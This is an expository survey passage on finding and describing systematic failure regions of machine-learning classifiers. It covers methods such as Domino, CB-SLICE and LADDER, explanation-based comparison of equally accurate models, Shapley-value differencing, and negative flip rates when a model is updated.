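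In the photographs, Domino ranked the region's exact name or a synonym first for 35 percent of the rare regions, 41 percent of those with a misleading correlation and 39 percent of those with wrong labels. The name was among the top ten phrases about half the time. This is impressive for a choice among thousands of phrases, but a developer who relied on the first phrase would usually be misled.

Dividing the data into the cells of the confusion matrix is much simpler than Domino's mixture model, and it was better at finding error regions caused by a misleading correlation. This result is plausible because if a classifier detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the set of misses nearly matches the failure region. Any new method should have to beat this baseline.

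Embeddings from the inspected classifier were nearly 15 points worse than CLIP's at recovering known regions in photographs, although the gap was much smaller for those involving misleading correlations. A classifier probably keeps little information about attributes it doesn't use. CLIP keeps more of what people notice, but some of that may be irrelevant to the classifier.

### Does the description name what the classifier used?

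A phrase chosen by CLIP may not fit the group at all. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) examined face and bird datasets with labelled attributes. They found that images with nearby embeddings may share no attributes, while images that share many may have distant embeddings. Some groups of images with similar embeddings therefore have no good description.

Even a phrase that fits every image may have nothing to do with the errors. CLIP wasn't involved in the prediction, so its descriptions can't show what the classifier relied on. For example, "forest" might correctly describe a group of misclassified waterbirds when the classifier was relying on how dark the images were.

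Rezaei and colleagues address the poor fit by starting with descriptive tags. A tagging model assigns each photograph tags such as "grass" or "zoo", and the program checks every combination of up to four tags. It reports a combination if enough images have it, accuracy on those images is far below the class average, and dropping any one tag gives a group of images that is clearly easier to classify. For example, a classifier recognised 86 percent of the apes in one collection, but only 42 percent of black apes hanging from a branch.

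On 88,400 images in 17 classes, this search found 132 failure regions in under five minutes. But 100 tags give about four million combinations per class, and some will have low accuracy by chance. In a class with 82 percent accuracy, roughly one in 15,000 random groups of 30 images would fall 30 points below that average. Most combinations occur in fewer than 30 images, but it is still essential to check the regions on unseen images. Rezaei and colleagues did so and found similar drops.

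Tags describe a group reliably, but they come from a model other than the classifier. *DEXTER* (2025) uses the classifier itself to find the words, searching for those that maximise the classifier's output for a class. It still relies on CLIP to select the images that match those words. It did better than earlier methods on a collection of celebrity faces and about as well as them on a collection of birds.

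### Models that predict concepts first

With a concept bottleneck model, an analyst doesn't have to guess which concepts the label depends on. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design. One part of the network, g, looks at the image and predicts a list of concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". A second part, f, sees only this list and predicts the label:

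ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Developers can train the two parts, g and f, separately, train g first and then f on its output, or train both jointly. In each case, the training images need concept labels as well as class labels. Once trained, the model predicts the concepts itself.

A user can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the label changes. If a radiologist corrects a predicted bone spur that is really an artefact, the model recalculates the severity of the arthritis without it. This shows how the model uses the concept, not what causes arthritis. The change in the label is also meaningful only if the model predicts the concepts accurately, because otherwise the number called "bone spur" may measure something else.

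The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, in some tasks. Koh and colleagues compared joint bottleneck models with standard networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent and the standard network 17.5 percent. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model's typical error in the arthritis grade was slightly smaller, at 0.418 against 0.441.

### How CB-SLICE finds and explains a group

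*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for slice discovery. If the label depends only on the concepts, any systematic error must come either from a wrong concept or from how the model uses correct ones. CB-SLICE first identifies the concepts that most influenced the labels of the misclassified validation images.

For each concept i, it calculates the expected change in the prediction:

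Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is the original prediction. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p/q) measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero if they are equal.

Suppose a model wrongly calls a landbird on a lake a waterbird. It gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7. Konforti and colleagues use label predictors that take rounded concepts, so f receives a 1, and it returns an 80 percent probability of "waterbird". Setting the concept to 1 changes nothing. Setting it to 0 lowers the probability to 20 percent. The score is

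T = 0.3 · [0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2)] + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3 · 0.83 = 0.25.

"Black bill" has a predicted probability of 0.4, which rounds to 0. If setting it to 1 lowers the probability of "waterbird" only from 80 to 70 percent, its score is 0.4 · 0.028 = 0.01. "Medium size" therefore matters much more for this error.

The score can be low even when the model is confidently wrong about an influential concept. If the model had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, T would have been only 0.01 · 0.83 = 0.008, although the concept's influence would have been the same and the prediction even more wrong. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) designed the score in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* to choose which concepts an expert should check when the true values are unknown. CB-SLICE uses validation images with known concepts, so it could also take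 into account which ones the model got wrong. In Shin and colleagues' tests, correcting the concepts with the largest errors first worked exceptionally well.

CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then clusters the misclassified images by their logits for these concepts,

h = ln(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)).

Logits spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so the clustering can distinguish a fairly confident prediction from a nearly certain one. The clustering uses a mixture model, as in Domino, but adds two requirements. An image's cluster should predict its true concepts, and it should also predict the concepts the classifier assigned to it. This favours clusters whose images share a mistake, such as small birds that the classifier labels as medium-sized.

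To explain a cluster, CB-SLICE again changes each concept to 0 or 1, but now measures how much this affects the image's probability of belonging to the cluster. It averages the effect over the cluster's members and reports the concepts with the largest average effects as keywords. For each keyword, it also reports whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent and whether that prediction was correct. It ranks clusters higher if their members share the same wrong label and lie close together, and lower if they are very small.

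A keyword explains why an image is in a cluster, which isn't quite the same as why the model misclassified it. Restricting the clustering to influential concepts reduces this difference. One could test how well the keywords explain the errors by setting them to their true values and counting how many predicted labels become correct. Konforti and colleagues compare the keywords with those of other methods only through examples.

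### Tests on known failure regions

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failure regions. Waterbirds contains bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and the task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The table shows precision at 10, followed by homogeneity, for jointly trained bottleneck models.

| Dataset and task | Known failure regions | CB-SLICE | Domino |
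|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird or waterbird | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 |
| CelebA: male or female face | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum: sum of two digits | 1 + 1 when not in red, 2 + 2 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 |

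Homogeneity is the share of a whole cluster that belongs to the known region. If nine of a cluster's ten most typical members are waterbirds on land, but only 20 of its 40 members are, its precision at 10 is 0.9 and its homogeneity is 0.5. The researchers match each region with the cluster that has the highest precision and average the results over the regions.

Neither measure reflects how much of a region the method found. A cluster of ten waterbirds on land would get a perfect score even if most of the region were in other clusters. Konforti and colleagues defend this, arguing that one broad region can contain several distinct faults and that small, pure clusters separate them.

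CB-SLICE leads Domino partly because it clusters only errors, while Domino also clusters correct predictions. Waterbirds on land are 44 of the 3,696 validation images, about 1 percent, but about 16 of the joint model's roughly 95 errors. Sorting these errors by true class alone would give about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and about 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. The average homogeneity would be 0.53, more than twice Domino's. CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still clearly higher, but it also had ten clusters to Domino's four, which gave it more chances of a good match.

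The CelebA result is hard to interpret because the failure region is described as women with heavy make-up in the account of the dataset, but accuracy is reported by lipstick use, and the model was less accurate for women without lipstick. The joint model was right for 98 percent of the women with lipstick and 71 percent of the others.

### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

Because the keywords show whether each concept was correct, a developer can tell which part of the model failed. In one MNIST-Sum cluster, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it output 5 instead of 6. The fault is in the part that processes the image, and training on more examples of the confusing 3s should help.

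In another cluster, the model had read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The training data contained 250 images of this pair, but 225 were red, so the label predictor had only 25 plain grey examples to learn from. The developer needs more examples of the combination, or a label predictor that can add without being trained on every pair. Better digit recognition would not help, because the model already read the digits correctly.

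On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE gave a more specific diagnosis than "landbirds on water". The joint model classified about 80 percent of those birds correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the failures. In one cluster of misclassified landbirds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94 percent of the birds labeled medium size in the data are waterbirds, and the figure is close to 100 percent for those with a lake in the background. The wrong size and the misleading background together would explain why the model misclassified these birds but not most landbirds on water.

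In several of the published examples, the other methods' descriptions were less useful than CB-SLICE's. For a group of women whom the model had classified as men, Domino's phrases included "man", and a method that extracts keywords from automatic captions produced "native". CLIP, which Domino uses to choose its phrases, may have made the same mistake as the classifier, in which case the description repeats the error instead of explaining it. These are selected examples, though, and Domino was describing groups that CB-SLICE had found.

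### The price of a concept bottleneck

CB-SLICE needs concept labels for the training and validation images, and it can describe a fault only in terms of the labelled concepts. In the tests, the researchers added the four backgrounds to the bird concepts and "red" to the digit concepts, so the planted flaws were easy to describe. Without the background concepts, CB-SLICE could still have found clusters of errors in size and bill, but it could not have described them with the word "lake".

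Other programs can generate concept labels when experts are too expensive. For MetaShift, the researchers used a ready-made list of concepts and had CLIP label the images. The bottleneck model does use the resulting numbers, but when CLIP's labels are wrong, the concept names attached to those numbers are misleading. The objection to auxiliary models therefore still applies, but less strongly.

The special architecture is a more serious problem for a developer who already has an ordinary network. Training a bottleneck model on the same data gives the developer another model with different errors. The figures that Konforti and colleagues report show how different they can be:

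| Failure region | Standard network, accuracy | Joint bottleneck model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83% | 81% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75% | 64% |
| Blond men | 96% | 70% |
| Cats outdoors | 68% | 38% |
| Dogs indoors | 76% | 42% |

The standard network had hardly any trouble with blond men, so a diagnosis of errors on blond men would apply only to the bottleneck model. The diagnosis could still reveal gaps in the training data both models share, such as the shortage of blond men, and Konforti and colleagues propose the method mainly for debugging datasets. Developers can also add a concept layer to an existing network, which would keep the diagnosis closer to the model in use.

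### Medical images with reports and metadata

In medicine, existing text can supply the descriptions. *LADDER* (2024) uses radiology reports or image captions to find failure regions, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube. Liu and colleagues extended Domino to chest X-rays by joining each image's embedding to those of its report and its metadata, such as the camera position. They then looked for words that appeared more often in the reports or metadata of an error group than in those of correctly classified patients from the same class.

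The table shows the average precision at 10 over 100 runs for each of the faults they had planted.

| Information in the embedding | Devices as a spurious feature | Rare side views | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Report | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
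| All three | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on the side views, as expected when the metadata record the view. It did much worse than no clustering on wrong labels, where more than half of the runs produced no usable group. No combination was best for every fault, so an auditor who doesn't yet know the fault can't tell which one to use. Combining all the sources of information with equal weight often did worse than using fewer of them. The scores are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run.

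The words were more consistent. "Tube" and "line" appeared for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. For the wrong labels, "portable" came up repeatedly, which is a good clue because portable machines take frontal X-rays. A radiologist would probably recognise the connection, but a developer without medical training might dismiss the word as unrelated.

In a single preliminary run with wrong labels, clustering only the misclassified images within each class more than doubled precision for every embedding except metadata alone. CB-SLICE also starts from only the errors, so leaving out correctly classified images may matter as much as the choice of embedding.

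### Object detection

An object detector can make several mistakes in one picture, so labelling the whole picture "right" or "wrong" loses information. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines each object or error separately. A language model generates conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and others come from descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1.

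The program keeps a condition if the error rate rises as objects fit it better. It calculates the slope in a sliding window over the better-fitting objects and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. For example, it kept dumpsters that look like trucks but rejected very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes false alarms more likely, but a version that used rank correlation and corrected for testing many conditions performed about equally well.

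On a benchmark of detection errors, the new method had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches through combinations of tags. The difference in output length matters more to a reader. HiBug2 returned 3,666 groups, 36 percent of which matched a known failure region in meaning. The new method returned 102 conditions, and 74 percent of them matched one. Tags can record that a picture contains a bicycle, a person and something hidden, but not whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person.

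Zhang and colleagues also used a discovered region to improve a detector. Extra training on all bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6. This is good evidence that the region was useful, although the two training methods differed in more than the choice of images.

Researchers are starting to apply similar ideas to systems built on language models. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) group a program-repair agent's test cases by the behavior recorded in its logs. After an update, they rerun a few cases from each group and rank the groups by how likely the update is to have broken them.

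### What the benchmark scores measure

These scores measure how well a method recovers flaws that the researchers already knew about, and usually planted. This allows objective comparison, but real faults may be subtler, overlap, or have no simple name. In the detection benchmark, three experts defined 42 failure regions for detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to them. The researchers then replaced every prediction outside these regions with the correct answer, so a method tested on this data never has to separate a systematic failure from the scattered errors that a real detector makes.

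Precision at 10 also ignores clusters that match no known region. A method that returned two good clusters and eight meaningless ones would score the same as one that returned only the two good ones, even though a developer wouldn't know which two of the ten to read. The measure can also be too strict, because a method that finds a real but unplanted fault in a trained model gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated predictions, with errors outside the planted region scattered at random.

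Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.42 to 0.72, depending on the classifier. Konforti and colleagues resampled the validation images to match the training data, which made the failure regions rare. The regions are much easier to find in the standard validation set because it is balanced within each class.

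The best available check on a region that nobody planted is to collect new inputs that fit its description and measure the classifier's error rate on them. Rezaei and colleagues did this by generating 50 images for each of four descriptions per class, two of hard groups and two of easy ones. The classifier did worse on the hard groups. This tests whether a description alone is enough to predict failure, but not whether people can find the right description when a method shows them only a group of images. Researchers have studied that question separately.

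## Do two equally accurate models rely on the same evidence?

Two classifiers with the same error rate can give the same correct answers for different reasons. Searching for failure regions won't reveal this unless the test set contains inputs on which one of those reasons leads to wrong answers. A developer choosing between the two models can compare explanations of their predictions on the same inputs.

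### Horses, boats and sheep

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a Fisher vector classifier, the older design that recognised horses by a source tag, with a deep neural network. Both models detected 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 training images. The network had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the larger 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute heatmaps for both models on the 2007 test images.

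They scored each class by average precision. To compute it, they ranked all test images by the model's score for the class, calculated the share of true examples at different points down the ranking, and averaged the results.

| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Main evidence, Fisher vector | Main evidence, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | The source tag | The horse |
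| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | The water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | The texture of the wool, and the grass | The outline of the sheep |

The two models scored almost equally on horses but relied on different evidence. Removing the tag stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising a horse but hardly changed the network's heatmap or prediction.

The two models score differently on sheep, and the heatmaps suggest why. The Fisher vector classifier works on high-resolution images, in which wool is easy to recognise. It also counted grass as evidence for a sheep and a human face as evidence against one. The network receives smaller images and seemed to use the animal's contour. This explanation is only a hypothesis because it comes from two photographs. Changing the texture of the wool while keeping the outline would test it.

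The evidence for boats is stronger, because the average heatmap over many landscape photographs shows the same pattern as the individual ones. Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. For the Fisher vector classifier, the picture counted strongly against "boat", and it chose the label "aeroplane", while for the network the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat. One picture can't show how large the drop in accuracy would be, but the heatmaps had correctly indicated which model would have trouble.

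Bach and colleagues attribute the different strategies partly to the network's depth. Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of cat and horse in varied settings. They also point to the way the Fisher vector classifier divides a picture into areas and describes each one separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The comparison can't separate these causes because the models differed in both design and training data.

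### How much context does a model use?

Bach and colleagues also measured the use of context for all 20 classes. PASCAL VOC includes a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object. The outside-inside relevance ratio compares the average relevance of the pixels outside the box with the average inside it:

μ = [ (1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q ] / [ (1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p ]

Here P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, q and p are pixels in those sets, and R is a pixel's relevance. A high ratio means the model relies heavily on the surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues later used a version that includes only pixels with positive relevance.

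The ratio compares average relevance per pixel, so it can be low even when a model uses a lot of context. Suppose an object's box covers 20 percent of a picture and contains half the total relevance. The average is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 inside the box and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 outside it. The ratio is therefore 0.25, although half the relevance lies outside the box. The box also contains some background, especially around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off.

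The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky, and it also used a lot of context for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, probably because a street doesn't help to tell them apart. Its ratio for sheep was also low because it relied on the wool, which is inside the box, so a low ratio doesn't mean that a model recognises the object's shape.

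The network's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that their network used the padding around aeroplane photographs as a cue. The two studies almost certainly examined the same network, because both describe the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same images at the same learning rate, and their average precision figures match to two decimal places for all 20 classes.

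The findings are compatible, because an average over the whole class can hide the small cluster of images in which the padding mattered most. The padding also lies outside the original photograph, so a calculation restricted to the photograph would miss it. A low average ratio is good evidence that a model usually relies on the object, but it can't rule out a spurious feature in some images.

### Can people pick the better model?

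Lay users can choose between two classifiers by comparing their explanations, at least when one has an obvious flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. The classifier trained on raw text had higher test accuracy, but the one trained on cleaned text did better on web pages from other sources.

The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side and limited to six words each. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the positions of the classifiers. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

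The researchers compared explanations from LIME with explanations from a greedy search much like the one for removal sets. They also compared random documents with documents chosen by submodular pick, which they adapted to alternate between the two classifiers. They tested each of the four combinations with 100 people.

Participants were good at identifying the better classifier with all four combinations of explanation method and document selection. They made more correct choices with LIME than with the greedy search, whether the researchers chose the documents by submodular pick or at random. With both kinds of explanation, they did much better when the documents came from submodular pick.

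The result is encouraging, but all the participants judged the same pair of classifiers. "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, and the people who cleaned the training data had removed words like it. The experiment also had no group that saw the documents without explanations.

For a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to collections of book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in one class and 20 percent of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers then trained random forests, which combine decision trees, until they had many pairs with validation accuracies within 0.1 percent of each other but test accuracies at least 5 percent apart.

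A simulated user read a few explanations from the validation set and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy. The user then chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better model most often with LIME and submodular pick, and the advantage over randomly chosen examples was largest when the user saw few explanations.

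This is direct evidence that explanations can distinguish between models when validation accuracy cannot. However, the simulated user always knew which features were fake, and a real user often doesn't. For example, choosing between the hospital models with and without diagnoses depended on knowing when doctors enter a diagnosis.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

With Shapley values, a developer can compare two models f and g by subtraction. Let v_f(S) be the average score of f when the features in S keep their values from the input x and the others take their values from a set of background examples. If both models use the same background examples, then

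v_{f−g}(S) = v_f(S) − v_g(S),

because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Write w_S for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to the set S. Then

φᵢ(f − g) = Σ w_S · [v_{f−g}(S ∪ {i}) − v_{f−g}(S)]

= Σ w_S · [v_f(S ∪ {i}) − v_f(S)] − Σ w_S · [v_g(S ∪ {i}) − v_g(S)]

= φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g).

The Shapley values for the difference between two models, f − g, equal the Shapley values for f minus those for g. A developer who already has both sets only needs to subtract them to explain why one model gives a higher score. For an input x, these differences add up to f(x) − g(x) minus the average of f − g over the background examples.

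The identity fails if the two calculations use different backgrounds, or if one explains a probability and the other a logit. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two attribution methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and treat absent features in the same way before interpreting a disagreement between them.

Even a correct subtraction needs careful interpretation. Let f = 2a and g = a + b, and set absent features to 0.

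| Input | f | g | Attribution of f to (a, b) | Attribution of g to (a, b) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The models give the same score on the first input, but their attributions differ because only g uses b. On the second input, this difference leads to different scores, 2 and 0. If a and b were always equal, the models would never disagree, and the difference in attributions wouldn't matter in practice. A developer can't determine from the attributions whether inputs like the second one will occur.

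The result also depends on how the calculation fills in absent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two methods in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The interventional method draws absent features from the background, regardless of the known ones. For a linear model with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, it assigns feature i the value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is how the attributions in the table were calculated. The observational method estimates absent features from the known ones, so correlated features share credit.

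Suppose a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. On the first input, the observational method gives attributions of (2 − ρ, ρ) for f and (1, 1) for g. At a correlation of 0.9, these are (1.1, 0.9) and (1, 1), so the models look almost the same. This describes their behaviour on the existing data reasonably well, since the typical gap between their scores there is √(2(1 − ρ)) = 0.45. But if the correlation later falls to 0, the typical gap rises to 1.41, and someone relying on the observational attributions would have had little warning.

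The interventional method is therefore better for finding how two models might diverge. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage when they explained a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to the average in order of attribution, and the predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. In a model of mortality, the observational method assigned importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use. But the observational method did better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a drug, because the aim there was to learn about the data rather than the model.

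The disadvantage of the interventional method is that it evaluates models on combinations of features that may be impossible, such as a pregnant man. Two models that agree on every real person can still differ on these combinations.

### Different attributions at the same accuracy

Recent studies suggest that equally accurate models often have different attributions. This would be a problem for anyone who treats one model's explanation as the only explanation of a decision, since another model with the same accuracy might have given a different one.

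In *EvoXplain* (December 2025), Bensmail studied what happens when a developer retrains one kind of model. Bensmail split a breast cancer dataset into training and test data in ten different ways and fitted 1,000 logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers, for each split. The fits differed in a setting called C, where a lower value penalizes large weights more strongly. For each model, Bensmail averaged the size of each feature's Shapley values over the test set, then clustered the models by these averages.

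Every division produced two or three clusters. In one division, the 556 models with C below about 1.7 averaged 97.1 percent accuracy, and the 444 models with higher values averaged 96.3 percent. The difference amounts to one or two of the 171 tumours in the test set. The first group relied most on measurements of size, such as the largest radius, while the second gave more weight to features such as the variation in a tumour's fractal dimension. Results were similar on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

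The example of f and g shows how C can have this effect. If a and b are nearly equal in the training data, 2a and a + b fit almost equally well. But the penalty in these models is the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for 2a and 2 for a + b. A strong penalty therefore favours a + b, while under a weak one the choice depends on small quirks in the data.

A later version of the study describes the change as gradual, and the clusters don't show two separate strategies. That version used 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Models on the two sides of the dividing line gave the same label in 98.97 percent of cases, but the lists of the 50 most important genes at the two ends of the range of C shared only about 34 genes. HMGCS2 was in the list for low C in 73 of 100 splits of the data and never in the list for high C.

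In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026), Thackshanaramana trained four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds. For test inputs that all five models labeled the same, the study compared how each pair of models ranked the features by Shapley value. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

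A further comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the kind of model largely determines the explanation. The figures for linear and tree models support this, but the explanations of two neural networks disagreed almost as often as those of a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana suggests that randomness in training the networks causes this disagreement.

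The differences often affected the most important features. For 200 people in a census dataset, a tree model and a logistic regression predicted the same income class, but their top three features differed in 99.5 percent of cases. The tree model gave more weight to marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression gave more weight to education, sex and age. The tree model can still infer a person's sex from the relationship feature, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". An auditor looking for sex discrimination might miss this and object only to the logistic regression.

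Both studies had a control that was less informative than it looks. When Bensmail fixed C, all the explanations fell into one cluster, but the fitting procedure was deterministic, so repeated runs on each division produced the same model. Thackshanaramana found a correlation of 1.000 between tree models trained with different seeds, probably also because the program makes no random choices at its default settings. In the later version of Bensmail's study, tree models that did use random sampling still had very similar attributions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.984, where 1 means that the lists are proportional. This is better evidence that retraining such models doesn't change their explanations much.

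### An artefact or a warning?

These differences may be artefacts of the explanation method. Suppose one network computes logits of 0 and z for two classes, and another computes −2z and −z. Their probabilities are identical, because these depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is z in both cases. But an attribution of the second logit has opposite signs in the two networks. Bensmail found reversed attributions of this kind in a small minority of neural networks. The reversals disappeared when LIME explained the probability instead of the logit.

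Part of the gap between trees and linear models may also be an artefact of how the Shapley values were calculated. Thackshanaramana used one program for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and by default the two fill in absent features differently. LIME uses the same procedure for every model, and on five of the datasets it gave a gap in average correlation of only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for Shapley values on all 24. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear formulas, which could make any two models look more alike. Repeating the study with a single interventional calculation for all the models would show which explanation is right.

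If the calculation is exact and the same for both models, different attributions reflect some real difference between the models. Interventional Shapley values depend only on a model's scores for mixtures of the input and the background examples, so two models that gave the same score for every mixture would have equal attributions. In the example, f and g agree at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 2 and 1. However, the mixtures on which two models differ may not resemble anything in real data.

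The other reading is that models with different attributions will behave differently on new data. In both studies, the models already behaved differently on the existing data, so matching labels on selected inputs doesn't make two models equivalent. Bensmail compared a typical model from each of two breast cancer clusters and found that their predicted probabilities of malignancy differed by 0.049 on average and by as much as 0.848. For one benign tumour, the two models predicted a 15 percent and a 99.9 percent probability of malignancy. In Thackshanaramana's study, all five models agreed on only 68.3 percent of the test inputs, and the logistic regression was less accurate than the best tree model (79.2 against 82.7 percent).

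But a developer could have found these gaps by comparing the models' scores, so they don't show that the attributions predicted anything. The shipwreck and the simulation with artificial features are better evidence for the second reading. In both cases, the explanations indicated in advance which model would do worse when a familiar cue disappeared. Neither of the two recent studies tested its models on data in which the correlated features were no longer correlated.

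An experiment could separate the two readings as follows:

1. Train many pairs of models and keep those with nearly the same score on every validation input, so that equal accuracy doesn't hide existing disagreements.
2. Explain the same output of both models with the same method and background. Before looking at any new data, record which features the models use differently and what disagreement this predicts.
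3. Collect real inputs in which those features come apart, such as boats in dry dock or patients from a hospital with different prescribing habits.
4. Compare the disagreement on these inputs with that of control pairs, which have equally similar validation scores but also similar attributions.

If the pairs with different attributions disagree more than the control pairs, and in the predicted direction, the attributions were a useful warning. If they don't, the differences in attribution were either artefacts or involved combinations of feature values that the new data doesn't contain. Shuffling a feature's values among the existing inputs would be an unfair test, because interventional Shapley values already average over inputs mixed in this way, so some disagreement would be guaranteed.

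The third step is the hardest because it requires finding real inputs on which the models might disagree. If they already disagree on some unlabelled inputs, a difference model could help with the search. This is a third, readable model that learns to predict where the other two disagree. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, but showing which model is right does. With f = 2a and g = a + b, the better model when a and b differ depends on whether the true outcome follows a alone or both features, and neither attribution contains that information.

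## How can the inputs on which two models disagree be described?

When two models label the same test set, every input falls into one of four cells. Both models are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, or both are wrong. Here are the counts for two invented spam filters on 1,000 messages:

| | Second filter right | Second filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First filter right | 820 | 80 |
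| First filter wrong | 80 | 20 |

Both filters have an accuracy of 90 percent, but they give different labels to 160 messages. Two filters have equal accuracy whenever the number of messages that only the first labels correctly equals the number that only the second labels correctly. At 90 percent accuracy, each number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so two such filters could disagree on up to 20 percent of the mail. With more than two classes, models can also disagree when both are wrong.

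Models with similar scores often disagree on many inputs. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Haldar, Saha and colleagues trained several models on each of 13 datasets. On a red wine dataset, the two models with the most similar test accuracy gave different labels to 52 percent of the inputs, while the two with the least similar accuracy differed on 37 percent.

The cells are especially useful when a developer replaces an old model with a new one. A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

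NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right).

Suppose an update to a filter corrects 60 old mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so that it classifies 920 of 1,000 messages correctly instead of 900. The negative flip rate is 40/900, or 4.4 percent, but overall accuracy shows only the two-point gain.

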